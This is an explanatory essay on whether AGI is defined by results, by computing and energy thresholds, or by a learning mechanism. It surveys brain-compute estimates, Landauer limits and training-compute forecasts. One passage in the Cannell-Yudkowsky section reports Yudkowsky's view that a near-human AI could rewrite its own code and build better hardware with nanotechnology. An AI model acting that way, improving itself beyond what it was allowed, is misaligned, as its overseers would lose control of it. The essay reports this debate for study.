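# Is artificial general intelligence a matter of enough resources or of the right learning mechanism?

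## Defining AGI by results, by resources or by mechanism

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Unlike a chess program, which does one job, an AGI could do, or learn to do, roughly any mental work that people do. People disagree on a more exact definition. The Interconnects newsletter essay *AGI is what you want it to be* points out that no regulator or academic body controls the term, and it already accepts GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, as AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a much stricter definition, under which an AI must outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

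What AGI is and what it would take to build it are separate questions. Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive from the amount of computation, energy or data it might need, called a resource threshold. Others hold a mechanism account, which says that AGI needs a particular way of learning or reasoning, whatever the resources. People on both sides easily go from claiming that AGI requires something to defining AGI by it, which makes it hard to tell what evidence would prove them wrong.

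### Models, training and FLOP

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Inference is using the finished model to answer or act.

Both consume computation, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s means operations per second, so it measures a rate, and converting between the two requires a length of time. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and ten thousand such chips perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. Training compute, the total computation used to produce a model, is measured in FLOP. Because the figures vary so widely, people compare them in orders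 of magnitude, or factors of ten. An increase from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold.

### Definitions by results

The most mathematical definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed what psychologists had written and boiled it down to one line: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is any game, puzzle or world that a computer could simulate, and it pays out a total reward of at most 1. The score of an agent π is

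Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ

The formula multiplies the total reward V that the agent can expect to collect in each environment by a weight, then adds up the results. The weight depends on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and it halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Simple environments therefore count most, but an agent has to do well in many of them to score highly. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, scores very low, below a crude program that only keeps statistics on which actions brought reward, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other.

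Nobody can compute this score exactly, since no program can work out K in general. Legg and Hutter offer a definition and leave the practical test to later work. Their scale also doesn't define a human level, and they wonder whether people would score very high. K also depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that a suitable choice of language can make any agent score as optimal. Legg and Hutter admit the dependence but expect it to matter little for highly capable agents.

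*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by comparison with humans. A system's grade is the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", means better than everyone, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The comparison group for each task is adults who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI fits most earlier uses of the term "AGI", and they rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging.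 *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also defines AGI as the Competent level, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

The levels set performance thresholds, but there is no agreed test for whether a system meets them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google's follow-up, still finds that existing efforts to measure progress fail to cover the breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

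OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues match this to their Virtuoso level, which is above Competent. They like that the definition doesn't depend on how a system works internally. They object that some aspects of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, and that law or custom could keep a capable system from ever realising its economic value. The charter doesn't specify which jobs count, how to compare systems with humans or who decides. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in April 2026, keeping the term AGI but leaving out the definition.

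*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the definition most like an exam. An AI counts as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

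| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing items in attention | 2 | 4 |
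| Long-term memory storage | Lasting retention of new experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that, under equal weights, a zero for memory storage takes away only a tenth of the marks. He doubts that a machine that retains nothing from one session to the next deserves to be called generally intelligent. His objection applies to partial scores but not to the definition itself, which requires all ten abilities. For comparing definitions, the omission of autonomous agency matters more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that it is not among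 the ten abilities, so a machine that waits for instructions could score 100% and still fail to meet OpenAI's requirement of high autonomy.

### Where resources and mechanisms enter definitions

None of these four definitions specifies an amount of computation, energy or data, or an architecture (the internal design of the system). Morris and colleagues make this a rule in the first of their six principles for defining AGI, "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes".

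The oldest definition of AGI is also the closest to a resource definition. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, whom Morris and colleagues credit with the first use of the term, wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". But he also required that they reason with general knowledge and be usable wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind.

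Other definitions count the use of resources against a system. Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, Bennett builds on him by asking how fast a system adapts and how much energy that takes, and François Chollet defines intelligence by the efficiency of learning. Under these definitions, a system that needs a larger data centre to do the same thing is less intelligent, which is nearly the opposite of treating resources as a threshold. Legg and Hutter leave resource limits out of their definition. They argue that if limits on computation apply to everything physical, a definition needn't mention them, and that if someone found a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. In their view, a smaller brain would not make a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human.

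Other definitions are based on mechanism. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. Morris and colleagues set this definition aside as impractical because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness.

### "AGI is X", "AGI needs X" and "X is a sign of AGI"

"AGI is X" is a definition, so no experiment can refute it, though a critic can show that it picks out the wrong things. It also leaves open whether anyone can build what it describes. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this point about superintelligence in an exchange that the computer scientist Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker argued that people can define a perpetual motion machine, and would recognize one, but that doesn't make one possible. Aaronson granted that he had no necessary and sufficient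 conditions for superintelligence but said he could still name feats that would convince him.

The claim that AGI needs X can mean that X is necessary or that X is sufficient. X is necessary if no AGI can exist without it, so a single AGI that lacked X would refute the claim. X is sufficient if every system that has it is an AGI, so a single system that had X but wasn't an AGI would refute that. Legg and Hutter record both kinds of objection to the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in typed conversation. Critics have objected that passing isn't sufficient for intelligence, since a machine might pass with canned answers, and that it isn't necessary, since a very intelligent machine might fail because it doesn't make human typing errors.

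Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that AGI cannot come from current neural networks "regardless of scale". This is a claim about what mechanism AGI requires. If he is right, AGI needs something that more resources cannot add to that design. His argument is conceptual and depends on his account of understanding. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic performance and separately says that the company expects to need "substantial resources" for its mission. Those resources are a means, so the definition would stay the same even if the company needed few of them.

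The claim that X is a useful sign of when AGI will come is weaker than the claim that X is necessary for AGI or the claim that it is sufficient. A child's height is a fair guide to her reading age because both rise as she gets older, though height is neither necessary nor sufficient for reading. Forecasts that date AGI by training compute can work in the same way. A few exceptions do not discredit a proxy of this kind, but a poor record of prediction would undermine it, as would a change in whatever made the two things move together.

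### Four test cases

Four imagined systems pull the definitions apart:

- A lookup table. The philosopher Ned Block described in 1981 a machine that passes the Turing test with nothing inside but an enormous list of questions and answers. Suppose that it answers every question correctly.
- An idle giant. A data centre larger than any in existence spends its days adding one to a number.
- An emulated brain. Software reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does.
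- A small learner. A program that runs on a laptop starts out knowing nothing and learns as well as a person.

The last two rows of the table list a threshold of computation and a way of learning as definitions of AGI, though few authors define it in either way.

| Definition | Lookup table | Idle giant | Emulated brain | Small learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Very high score, if it covers whole histories | Very low score | The score of the person copied | A person's score |
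| Levels of AGI (Competent) | Yes, if it covers whole histories | No | Borderline | Only after schooling |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, if it also acts unprompted | No | Not as one ordinary copy | Only if it ends up better than people |
| A Definition of AGI | Yes, if it also handles images and sound | No | Yes, if the person is well educated and the software runs at full speed | Only after schooling |
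| Enough computation | No, since looking things up is cheap | Yes | Depends on the hardware | No |
| The right way of learning | No | No | Yes, if the human way is the right one | Yes, if it learns in that way |

The idle giant shows that raw computation neither defines AGI nor is sufficient for it. A great deal of computation could still be necessary for AGI, or a good sign of it. The small learner, if anyone could write it, would show that so much computation isn't necessary. It would be weaker evidence against using computation as a proxy, since forecasters could still be right about how AGI will actually arrive.

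Whether the emulated brain qualifies as AGI depends on whose brain it is. An ordinary person translates much less well than the median translator and keeps accounts much less well than the median accountant. On a strict reading of "skilled adults", one faithful copy of that person may therefore not reach Competent AGI, even though humans are the standard example of general intelligence. OpenAI's bar is harder still to meet, unless the copy runs faster than a biological brain or many copies each learn a trade.

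How the small learner rates under each definition depends on when its ability is measured. Universal intelligence adds up an agent's reward over its whole life in each environment, so it credits fast learning from the start. If the small learner took the ten-ability exam on its first day, it would score almost nothing. Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues also review, requires only that a system can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, so the small learner meets it before it has learned anything.

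A lookup table with one entry per question cannot learn. If you told it on Monday that your cat is called Otto, it could not use that to answer when you asked for the name on Tuesday. It would therefore fail both the DeepMind scheme and the memory section of the ten-ability exam. Fixing this would require an entry for every possible history of the conversation. If only ten words could sensibly follow at each point, histories of a hundred words would already need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Somebody would also have to work out the answers, so the table would need little computation to use but an enormous amount of work to build.

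If the full table did exist, it would count as an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework, where an agent is a rule that leads from a history to the next action. The table is that rule written out in full. No measure of behaviour could tell it from a thinking machine that gave the same responses. Legg and Hutter accept this. If an agent succeeds across a huge range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic list. Their position is consistent, and it is hard to fault for anyone who mainly wants to know what a machine can do. Those who find it absurd have to add a condition about how the machine works internally. Dowe and Hájek proposed one for the Turing test, requiring the machine to hold a compressed representation of its subject. That condition rules out the table, but it also means that machines are no longer judged by results alone.

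The table is a bigger problem for tests than for definitions. An examiner can ask only a few thousand questions and must infer from the answers how the machine would do on the rest. That inference is usually safe for people, but Legg and Hutter warn that it may not be for a computer, which could be a collection of special routines for standard intelligence tests and nearly useless outside them. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Chollet argues that enough training data can produce skill without any general reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that examiners can use new ones. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that their exam requires coverage of many domains but not transfer to novel conditions. So even an examiner who defines AGI purely by results has a reason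 to ask how the machine gets its answers, because that affects whether it will do as well on questions it hasn't been asked.

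## The brain's processing rate and energy use as thresholds

The human brain is the one system that everybody accepts as generally intelligent, so people looking for a resource threshold for AGI have usually started there. They argue that the brain is a physical object that does a limited amount of processing each second, so a computer that can do as much should be able, with the right program, to do whatever the brain does. They then use the falling price of computing to estimate when such a computer will be affordable.

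Much depends on the condition "with the right program". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough. McCarthy thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec had been trying to make a computer see in three dimensions, and the computer was so slow that he concluded the machines were not fast enough.

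### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina picks out edges and movement, which robot vision programs also do, so he could count what the job costs a computer:

- The retina reports on about a million patches of the image ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
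- A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only a thousand, so scaling by neuron count with those figures would yield 10¹². Using volume instead raises the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

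Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's processing rate. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the computing power, an efficiency of one third would have sounded about as plausible.

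Moravec expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030. The subtitle of his article *Rise of the Robots* predicts that robots with such computers will start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He expected software to keep up because he thought AI had always advanced as quickly as researchers' computers got faster. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI programs kept running on about a million instructions a second because budgets shrank as prices fell. By 1998 they had 500 million, and machines were reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. In the previous section's terms, he treated computing power as both a requirement and a proxy, and the proxy works only while good programs appear soon after the hardware that can run them.

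The inventor Ray Kurzweil set the bar higher. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which he thinks enough to reproduce what each region does. A simulation that captured the important quirks of every neuron and connection would need 10¹⁹. He gets that by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² signals a second and 10³ calculations per signal. He also fitted a curve to a century of computer prices:

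log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The growth rate on this curve increases over time. On it, $1,000 buys the processing power of one brain (10¹⁶) around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. Kurzweil's most famous dates are for what machines will do. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and "the Singularity" by 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he grants that the software is more controversial than the hardware, and he expects engineers to develop it largely by working out how the brain works.

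The price of a real chip gives a rough test of the hardware forecasts. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, lists a data-centre chip, Nvidia's V100, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000. In the mid-1980s Moravec predicted 10¹³ operations a second at that price by 2020 or 2030, so he was if anything too cautious. Kurzweil's curve calls for about 10¹⁵ calculations a second per $1,000 in 2020, a hundred times what the V100 offered per dollar. Both comparisons are rough because operations, calculations and FLOPs are different units and data-centre chips are expensive.

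Moravec's forecast of AI itself was less accurate. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected human-level AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would do 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec himself reports that several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow in 2010. He could fairly reply, as he had argued in 1998, that nobody was going to use a supercomputer to imitate one person. Even so, the existence of hardware that fast plainly wasn't enough to produce human-level AI.

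### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match people. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He compares this to working out whether you have enough bricks for a bridge when only one such bridge exists. The number of bricks in that bridge would be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. His figures therefore don't define AGI or establish the minimum computing power it needs.

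The mechanistic method, to which he gives most weight, adds up the work of the brain's parts. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a spike passes from one neuron to the next at a junction called a synapse. Three numbers give the cost of passing the spikes on:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
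| FLOP needed per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

These estimates depend heavily on the assumed firing rate. Many earlier ones assume about 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith uses at most 1, because spikes take a lot of energy. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If Kurzweil had used 1 signal a second instead of 100, his estimate would have been 10¹⁷ instead of 10¹⁹, which is the top of Carlsmith's range.

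The low figure of 1 FLOP is for a single addition, in which a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the strength of the synapse. The high figure of 100 FLOP covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for computing how a spike's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, with room for anything else the single addition leaves out.

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. A simple neuron model takes roughly 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. The much more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 10⁶ per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in all. For learning, Carlsmith adds another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse. He adds nothing for the brain's slower chemical signals or for glia, its non-neuronal cells, because he thinks that although they matter, they are too slow, too loosely targeted or too few to change the total. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, the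 totals still fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Some of these inputs could be off by orders of magnitude. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, it would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second for the synapses alone. Neural networks that imitate single nerve cells can take 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, or between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but they still have no simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Simulating a nervous system in detail is a stricter goal than matching its abilities, but the lack of a working worm simulation suggests how little anyone can check these estimates. Carlsmith concedes all this but says that being unable to rule out the larger numbers isn't a reason to bet on them.

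The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do and scales up the computation they use to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith trusts this method less because it isn't clear whether the programs fully do the job, exactly what job the visual cortex does, or whether the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He treats estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

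The communication method compares how fast signals travel around the brain's network with how fast they travel around computers of known FLOP/s. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range Carlsmith reports but had not vetted. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. The agreement among published estimates adds less support than it seems to, because most of them multiply synapses by firing rates, and if that approach is wrong, so are all the estimates that use it. Carlsmith also warns that even if his best guesses are right, AI as capable as a brain won't necessarily come soon, because someone still has to create the software, and he doesn't estimate how hard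 that would be.

### One chip against one brain

A single modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which already matches the brain's speed by Carlsmith's central judgement. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who thinks AGI requires a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, has also estimated that one chip would be enough. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, exceeded the whole mechanistic range in 2020 but was not an AGI.

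Such cases don't refute Carlsmith's claim, because it is conditional on having the right software, but that condition also makes the claim hard to test. Running an AGI on one chip would confirm it. If nobody manages to, the reason might be that 10¹⁵ was too low or that nobody has found the right program, and the failure alone wouldn't show which.

The chip does fall short in memory, which Carlsmith's figures assume to be plentiful. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who argues in *Brain Efficiency* that AGI will have to resemble the brain, estimates that a 2021 graphics processor (GPU) was fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's pace but had less than a thousandth of the memory. On those numbers, even one artificial brain would need about a thousand GPUs, but together they could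 run a thousand copies of it at once, an average of one GPU per brain. This memory requirement would disappear if an AGI could manage with far fewer stored numbers than a brain has synapses.

Creating the program takes computation too. Training an image classifier called ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times what it needs to label one picture. A computer fast enough to run an AGI may therefore be far too slow to create one. For this reason, later forecasts count the total operations used in training and compare them with, among other things, the computation a brain does over a lifetime.

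### The Landauer limit

Energy gives a ceiling on the brain's processing that doesn't depend on synapses or firing rates. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and a machine resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states before the reset and has one afterwards. Its entropy, a measure of how many states a thing might be in, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T they do so by absorbing heat of at least

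E = kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit, the least energy that can erase one bit. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, however it works. Carlsmith cites a higher published ceiling of 1.6 × 10²², but its author used an energy per bit less than half that minimum.

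Converting erased bits to FLOP/s also assumes that a computer can imitate the brain with no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Carlsmith doesn't think the method is conclusive, but he considers it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than the limit allows. The limit is a very loose threshold, about seven million times his central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### How close the brain comes to the limit

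The gap between that ceiling and what the brain gets done affects how much AI can improve after AGI. Engineers who match the brain can go on to build something vastly better with the same electricity if the brain wastes nearly all its energy, but not if it wastes little.

Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. Before a nerve fibre can fire again, the cell has to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of it. He grants that evolution sometimes gets close to perfection, as with the enzyme ATP synthase, which may be nearly 100% efficient. But that enzyme is over 1.5 billion years old, and all metabolism depends on it. General intelligence is far younger, and he expects the brain's software to be less than 1% efficient even before counting the weaknesses of its hardware.

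Cannell puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. He accepts Landauer's physics but objects to using kT ln 2 as the standard for a working computer. The chance that random heat flips a bit is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. If E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half, and the bit stores no information. An energy of 1 electronvolt, more than fifty times the Landauer limit, lowers the chance to about 10⁻¹⁷ at room temperature.

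Precise operations need even more energy. Cannell treats a strong synapse as a device that multiplies with about 8 bits of precision, and calculates that it needs around 100,000 charged particles to average out the noise. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, one multiplication takes 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second take 0.16 to 1.6 watts. Wiring can add as much as a watt, because an ordinary wire loses energy along its whole length for every bit it carries. He puts the brain's consumption at 10 watts, which leaves room for about a tenfold improvement in energy efficiency.

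In a published reply, a critic disputed the standard of comparison. The critic argued that moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for sending it along a wire, and that a machine erasing a bit doesn't have to dissipate all the energy that holds it in place. The critic estimated that multiplying two 8-bit numbers need take no more than 0.32 electronvolts, whereas a synapse in Cannell's account uses about 10,000. This disagreement alone amounts to a factor of about 30,000, which is most of the gap between Cannell's factor of ten and Yudkowsky's half a million.

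Cannell answered that such savings need reversible computing, in which circuits recover their energy instead of losing it as heat. Brains don't work that way, and nobody knows how to mass-produce chips that do. He said hardly anyone was trying to build them. Another participant pointed out that "near the thermodynamic limits for computation" is a much stronger claim than "near the limits for conventional computers", and Cannell agreed that he should be more careful to say "conventional".

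Cannell's and Yudkowsky's numbers hardly conflict, since they measure the distance to different limits. Cannell's is the better guide to the next few generations of chips, and Yudkowsky's to what physics would eventually allow.

They also argued about heat, though neither side produced a worked design. Cannell had used the formula for a body that cools only by radiation to calculate that a brain shrunk to a tenth of its width at the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. His critic objected that brains and chips lose heat through contact with something cooler, such as blood or a metal plate, so engineers could build smaller devices and cool them more aggressively. Cannell replied that a coolant still has to carry the heat out through a surface, and the surface area shrinks faster than the heat output does.

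### Fast steps against many parallel ones

Yudkowsky separately argues that a computer could match the brain with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about a hundred sequential steps in the time it needs to recognise something. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip takes about a billion sequential steps a second.

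Parallel processors can't always make up for a lack of serial speed. A processor that takes 1,000 steps in a row can do the work of 1,000 processors that take one step each by handling their jobs in turn. But the 1,000 processors can't in general do the work of the fast one, because each step may need the result of the step before. Yudkowsky imagines a word processor on a computer that runs at 100 steps a second. It might need a billion cores looking up stored answers to keep up with the typist, but that wouldn't show that word processing inherently takes that much computation. He also argues that exact components can easily imitate noisy ones, but that it takes many noisy components to imitate an exact one.

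This shows that some tasks must take fewer resources on fast hardware, but not that general intelligence consists mostly of such tasks. Yudkowsky's argument makes his conclusion likely, but he treats it as obvious. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a computer that has to do everything a person can do will not need much less than the brain uses.

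Cannell denies that speed is such an advantage. A processor has to fetch data before it can work on it, and one that jumps around a large memory spends most of its time waiting. For a fixed energy budget, he argues, a designer can have a huge, slow memory or a small, fast one, and learning from decades of experience favours the huge one. Whether he is right depends on how much of thinking is a long chain of steps and how much is consulting a vast store of things already learned. Writing a proof seems to need the first and recognising a face the second, and an AGI has to do both.

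### What each side predicts

Cannell ties the date of AGI to the end of Moore's law, the trend towards smaller and more numerous transistors. He thinks the brain is near the practical limit and that GPUs of 2021 were within a factor of ten to a hundred of theirs. On this view, machines will match the brain only when chips have little left to gain, so progress beyond human level will be slower. If the brain were instead a million times short of the limit, chipmakers would have perhaps two decades of further progress to make after matching it, and an AI that improved its own hardware could make that progress much faster. Cannell also expects AGI to be brain-like in design and to need computation, data and even upbringing roughly as humans do. In the later debate he described the path as fast but mostly smooth, with a singularity around 2048.

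Yudkowsky gives no date for AGI. The timing depends on computing power, the growth of knowledge about intelligence, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Of these, only computing power can be graphed neatly. He thinks both hardware and software could be much better than the brain's. According to Cannell, Yudkowsky expects an AI not much smarter than people to rewrite its own code, quickly become far more efficient, and then build better hardware with nanotechnology.

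Others in the debate pointed out that rewriting code doesn't change the energy efficiency of the chip it runs on, so software could still improve suddenly even if all of Cannell's claims about energy are correct. Cannell argues against such a leap on the grounds that the brain's software must be reasonably efficient too, though he admits this argument is softer and less quantitative. It relies partly on his record of having predicted that scaling up neural networks would work.

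The efficiency limit also applies per watt, so it doesn't cap the total power a system can use. When a critic said that an AI could use more GPUs, Cannell answered that Nvidia didn't yet make a million of its best GPUs in a year. That was a reasonable objection to an overnight leap but a weak one to a leap over several years. The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, which is enough to run a million chips if each uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling.

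### Energy as a condition or a cost

A gigawatt would power 50 million brains at 20 watts each. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years, which a gigawatt data centre uses in about 20 seconds. Comparing the data centre with a single brain exaggerates AI's inefficiency, because the data centre does the work of many brains. A million chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to a million brains by Carlsmith's central figure. A gigawatt data centre with that many chips therefore uses a kilowatt for each brain's worth of processing, fifty times what a brain uses. Cannell found a similar ratio, about thirty, for the GPUs of 2021.

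The total of 10²¹ is also the rate that Carlsmith thinks the brain is very unlikely to exceed. If his estimates are even roughly right, the largest sites already have enough raw speed for at least one human-level mind, and a lack of speed would not explain a failure to produce one.

Nobody in this debate defines AGI by its energy use, and doing so would make little sense, because a program gives the same answers on a chip that uses ten times as much electricity. A conventional computer must use some energy to erase each bit, but at body temperature this physical limit, called the Landauer minimum, is only about 3 watts for 10²¹ erasures a second. Every real chip uses far more than that minimum. In practice, its power draw depends on how many operations the program needs and how efficient the hardware is, so energy is not a separate threshold.

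Energy use does affect the cost of running an AGI. Moravec thought that human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a one-kilowatt chip costs ten cents an hour to power, so electricity wouldn't stop a one-chip AGI from competing with human wages. If each copy needed a thousand chips, the electricity would cost $100 an hour, which is more than most workers cost. A shortage of power stations could also delay AGI by limiting how many chips its builders can run, just as a shortage of chips could.

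## Training compute as a threshold

Forecasters have shifted from using the brain's computing speed as a benchmark to estimating the total computation needed to produce a mind, because training a program takes far more computation than running it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes this shift. Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers with the brain's operations per second. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train something like a brain.

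Total training compute is useful for forecasting because it can be converted into a cost. Chip time costs roughly the same whether a hundred thousand chips do the work in twelve days or a thousand do it in about three years. A forecaster who knows the price of a FLOP and how much companies will spend can therefore work out the year a company could first afford a given total.

### A lifetime of brain activity

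The simplest total is the computation that a brain performs while its owner grows up. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 10⁹ seconds is about 32 years, so

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's full range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would put the lifetime figure anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶.

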